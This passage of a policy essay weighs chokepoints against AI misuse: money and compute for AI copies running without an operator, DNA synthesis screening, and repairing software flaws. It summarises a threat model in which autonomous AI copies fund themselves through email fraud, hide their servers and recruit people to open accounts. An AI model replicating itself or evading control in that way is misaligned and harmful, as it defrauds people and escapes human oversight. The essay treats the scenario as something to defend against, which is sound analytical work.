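So far a person has always been behind the agent. A copy with no human operator would have to earn money and use it to rent or buy computing power. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), the research organisation METR examined whether copies could do this on a large scale and found no decisive barrier.

METR's main example of income was business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a supplier or manager and trick staff into sending money. METR estimated that AI agents would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of this market. It thought that shell companies could probably get past basic identity checks on chip purchases, and that agents could also buy gaming graphics cards from ordinary shops. Agents could make most of their computers hard for the authorities to find by spreading them over many hidden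 sites.

A server that runs GLM-5.3 at its published precision costs about $24 an hour, or $210,000 a year. Every $100 million of income would therefore pay for about 475 servers for a year, each able to run many agents at once. Keeping a single copy running on such a server costs $576 a day. The copy needs a continuous supply of money, as a leaking cooler needs refrigerant, so blocking its income would shut it down once its savings ran out.

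In 2024, a copy of one of the strongest models would first have had to escape from its developer's computers or be stolen. Anyone can skip that step with a model whose weights are open. Models have also become much better at the other steps in replicating themselves. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which tests the skills this requires. The best models could rent cloud servers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. By the end of that year, the institute reported that success on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60%.

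These were simplified tests, and nobody was trying to shut the agents down. A copy in the real world would have to keep its accounts open while banks and cloud companies looked for fraud. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are weak evidence about whether a copy could do this, because OpenAI was paying for their computing and they did not need to earn money. As models improve, their lack of skill will be less of a safeguard, and more will depend on whether banks and cloud companies refuse to serve them.

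Banks can sometimes block the money even after a scam has worked. In 2023 the FBI's recovery team had banks freeze about 71% of the money at stake in the cases it handled, though those cases involved only victims who reported quickly enough for the team to act. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a criminal who took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to support a $1.5 million transfer. The bank detected and stopped the transfer with help from the AI model Claude Mythos Preview.

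A copy could also recruit a person to open accounts for it, whether or not that person knew who the accounts were for. Criminals already pay people to pass stolen money through their bank accounts, and banks have never completely stopped this. A program could exploit the same weakness in controls on money.

### Ordering DNA

A model needs very little computing power to give advice on a biological weapon, but it can't produce the physical materials. Laboratories usually order specific pieces of DNA from companies that make them. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff examine the order and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it.

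An order can therefore reveal a harmful purpose, just as it did when a buyer requested a part that fitted only the F-14. Most customers order harmless sequences and never notice the check. Researchers who study dangerous organisms face questions, but they can usually show where they work and why they need the material.

Much of this screening is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, supply roughly 80% of the world market and have agreed to screen both orders and customers. The other 20% matters because a buyer needs only one willing seller. Members' checks can also fail. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them.

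At the start of 2026, no American federal law required every seller to screen. A 2024 framework told institutions spending federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the office missed the deadline and had still not issued a replacement when 2026 began. Early that year Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require all sellers to screen. The European Commission had proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, as part of a law on biotechnology. Britain's 2024 guidance was voluntary.

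AI tools for designing proteins can also propose versions of a known toxin that might work the same way but have a different sequence, so screening software that looks for known sequences may miss them. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, many of them at Microsoft, tested this in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern on a computer and ran them through four screening tools, which missed many of the variants.

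The researchers told the toolmakers and worked with them on software fixes before publishing. The improved tools caught an average of about 97% of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to keep their harmful function. The researchers never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. They gave the sensitive data to an independent biosecurity organisation, which decides who may see it.

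These fixes protect every supplier that installs them, whichever AI model a customer used. They do nothing about suppliers that don't screen, or about laboratories with their own DNA-making machines, unless the manufacturer builds in screening. A person who obtained the DNA would still need other materials and considerable laboratory skill to make a weapon, which makes screening more useful than it would be as the only obstacle.

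### Repairing flaws before an attacker finds them

A model that attacks software needs a flaw that nobody has repaired. GLM-5.3 more than doubles its predecessor's scores on exploitation tests, according to Z.ai's model page, but that ability is no use against a program with no suitable flaw. Repairing a flaw prevents every attacker from using it, including those who run private copies of the model.

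Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It gave about 50 partners, including companies whose software much of the internet depends on, access to its Mythos Preview model before models of similar ability became widely available. By 22 May the project had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic rated as high or critical severity. Cloudflare found about 400 of them, along with 1,600 less serious bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

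Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed. It gave fuller figures for a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a full check | 530 |
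| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a lower rate of 6%, or 97 repairs for 1,596 reports. Those reports probably include less serious flaws, which maintainers have less reason to fix quickly.

The number of repairs was low partly because security researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and Anthropic was still early in that period. It may also have missed repairs that maintainers didn't announce. But it acknowledged that the low number also reflected a shortage of people to do the work. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

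Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. That figure presumably covers only flaws already repaired, and quick repairs finish first, so the eventual average is likely to be longer. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. If the 75 repairs took two months, repairing those 827 and the 455 already reported would take almost three years at the same pace.

Companies can repair flaws faster in their own code because they don't have to report each one to an outside volunteer and wait. In three weeks, business customers used another Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws.

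Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticises the project for the small number of repairs and for withholding details that outsiders would need to check its claims. It also disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The project has to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, because publishing them would help attackers. The criticism about withheld details is stronger for flaws already repaired, and it applies particularly to the figure of 10,000, which comes largely from partners' reports.

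A software repair protects a computer only after the user installs it. Suppose a program with a flaw is on a million computers, and each month users install the repair on half of those that still lack it. After three months, 125,000 computers will still be open to attack. Publishing the repair also shows attackers where the flaw is, so owners who delay can be in more danger than before its release.

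The value of repairing only some of a program's flaws depends on how many an attacker needs. Suppose defenders have repaired 90% of the flaws, and an attacker finds five at random. The chance that all five have been repaired is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the attacker has a 41% chance of finding at least one that still works. If defenders repair 99%, the attacker's chance falls to 5%.

Some attacks, including many on browsers, need several flaws in sequence, so repairing any one of them stops the attack. If an attack needs three flaws and each independently has a 90% chance of having been repaired, the chance that all three still work is one in a thousand. In practice the chances aren't independent, because attackers and defenders with similar models will tend to find the same flaws. That helps defenders who search first and can repair what they find.

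Glasswing's partners had four to five months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. That was enough time for a company with a large security team to fix many flaws, but probably not for volunteers with a long backlog, or for hospitals and factories that can't easily stop their equipment to update it.

### How the four inputs compare

The six tests give different answers for each input.

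| Test | Accounts | Money and rented servers | Made-to-order DNA | Unrepaired flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it needed? | For much fraud, but not for many break-ins | By copies that nobody else pays for | For some biological weapons | For many break-ins |
| Is it hard to replace? | No, agents can use stolen or borrowed accounts | Partly, since human helpers can supply both | Partly, since some sellers don't screen | Partly, since attackers can use other flaws or stolen passwords |
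| Is it hard to stockpile? | No | No | No | Yes, because a repair makes a hoarded flaw useless |
| Are there few suppliers within reach? | No, every website decides for itself | Few large banks, but many hosts | Yes, mostly | One maintainer per program, often overloaded |
| Does each harmful act use much of it? | Only if services limit each account | Yes, if the copy runs for long | No | No, one can be enough |
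| Can suppliers deny it to harmful users alone? | Poorly | Partly | Fairly well | They don't have to |

DNA screening does best on the last test, because an order can show what the DNA is for. It also needs legal force more than the other controls do, because even a few sellers that don't screen can supply the buyers that others refuse.

Repairing a software flaw doesn't require anyone to tell criminals from researchers, because owners of the program lose almost nothing when its maintainer removes the flaw. Repairs also last longer than refusals. A customer refused by one bank or host can try another the next day, while an attacker has to find a different flaw once the first is fixed.

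Accounts score worst, but services can improve the accounts' result on the fifth test. If a bank limits each account to $500 a day in online transfers to new recipients, stealing $200 million that way takes 400,000 account-days. Without the limit, a few large transfers might be enough. The limit makes theft use up many accounts, and the bank doesn't have to detect which customers are agents.

### Putting the defence at the target

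Loosemore recommends limits of this kind for public services and businesses. They should check an agent's credentials when it presents them, but also protect any action that matters with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These measures still work when the software doesn't identify itself.

Such defences also help whichever model an attacker uses, unlike controls on chips or hosting. A bank that confirms large transfers by a separate route is safer whether a fraudster uses GLM-5.3, a later model or no model. The target also has its own incentive to act, because it would suffer the loss. Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers supports legal duties only where that incentive is too weak, as when a careless company exposes its customers' data and the customers bear most of the harm.

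The burden falls on far more people, however. When one developer releases a model, every bank, hospital and website has to consider whether its defences are still good enough. Rijo reports that Cloudflare argues websites bear the burden of nearly all of 14 problems it attributes to AI agents, though Cloudflare has an interest in this argument because it sells protection against such traffic. Large companies can pay for that protection, but a town council or small clinic may not have anyone who knows which updates it has missed.

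Extra checks also inconvenience honest users. A confirmation sent to a phone is a nuisance for most people, but it may shut out those who have no phone or who rely on an agent because of a disability. A payment cap that stops a thief can also delay a house deposit. Services can reduce the burden by checking only unusual or irreversible actions, but they will sometimes misjudge which actions qualify.

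Some equipment runs software that can't be repaired because the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates or has closed. Its owners can put it on a separate network, replace it or accept the risk. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any one repair arriving in time, such as secure default settings, a second proof of identity at login and detailed logs. It has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers handle bug reports. Anthropic therefore bears some of the cost of the extra work its models are creating.
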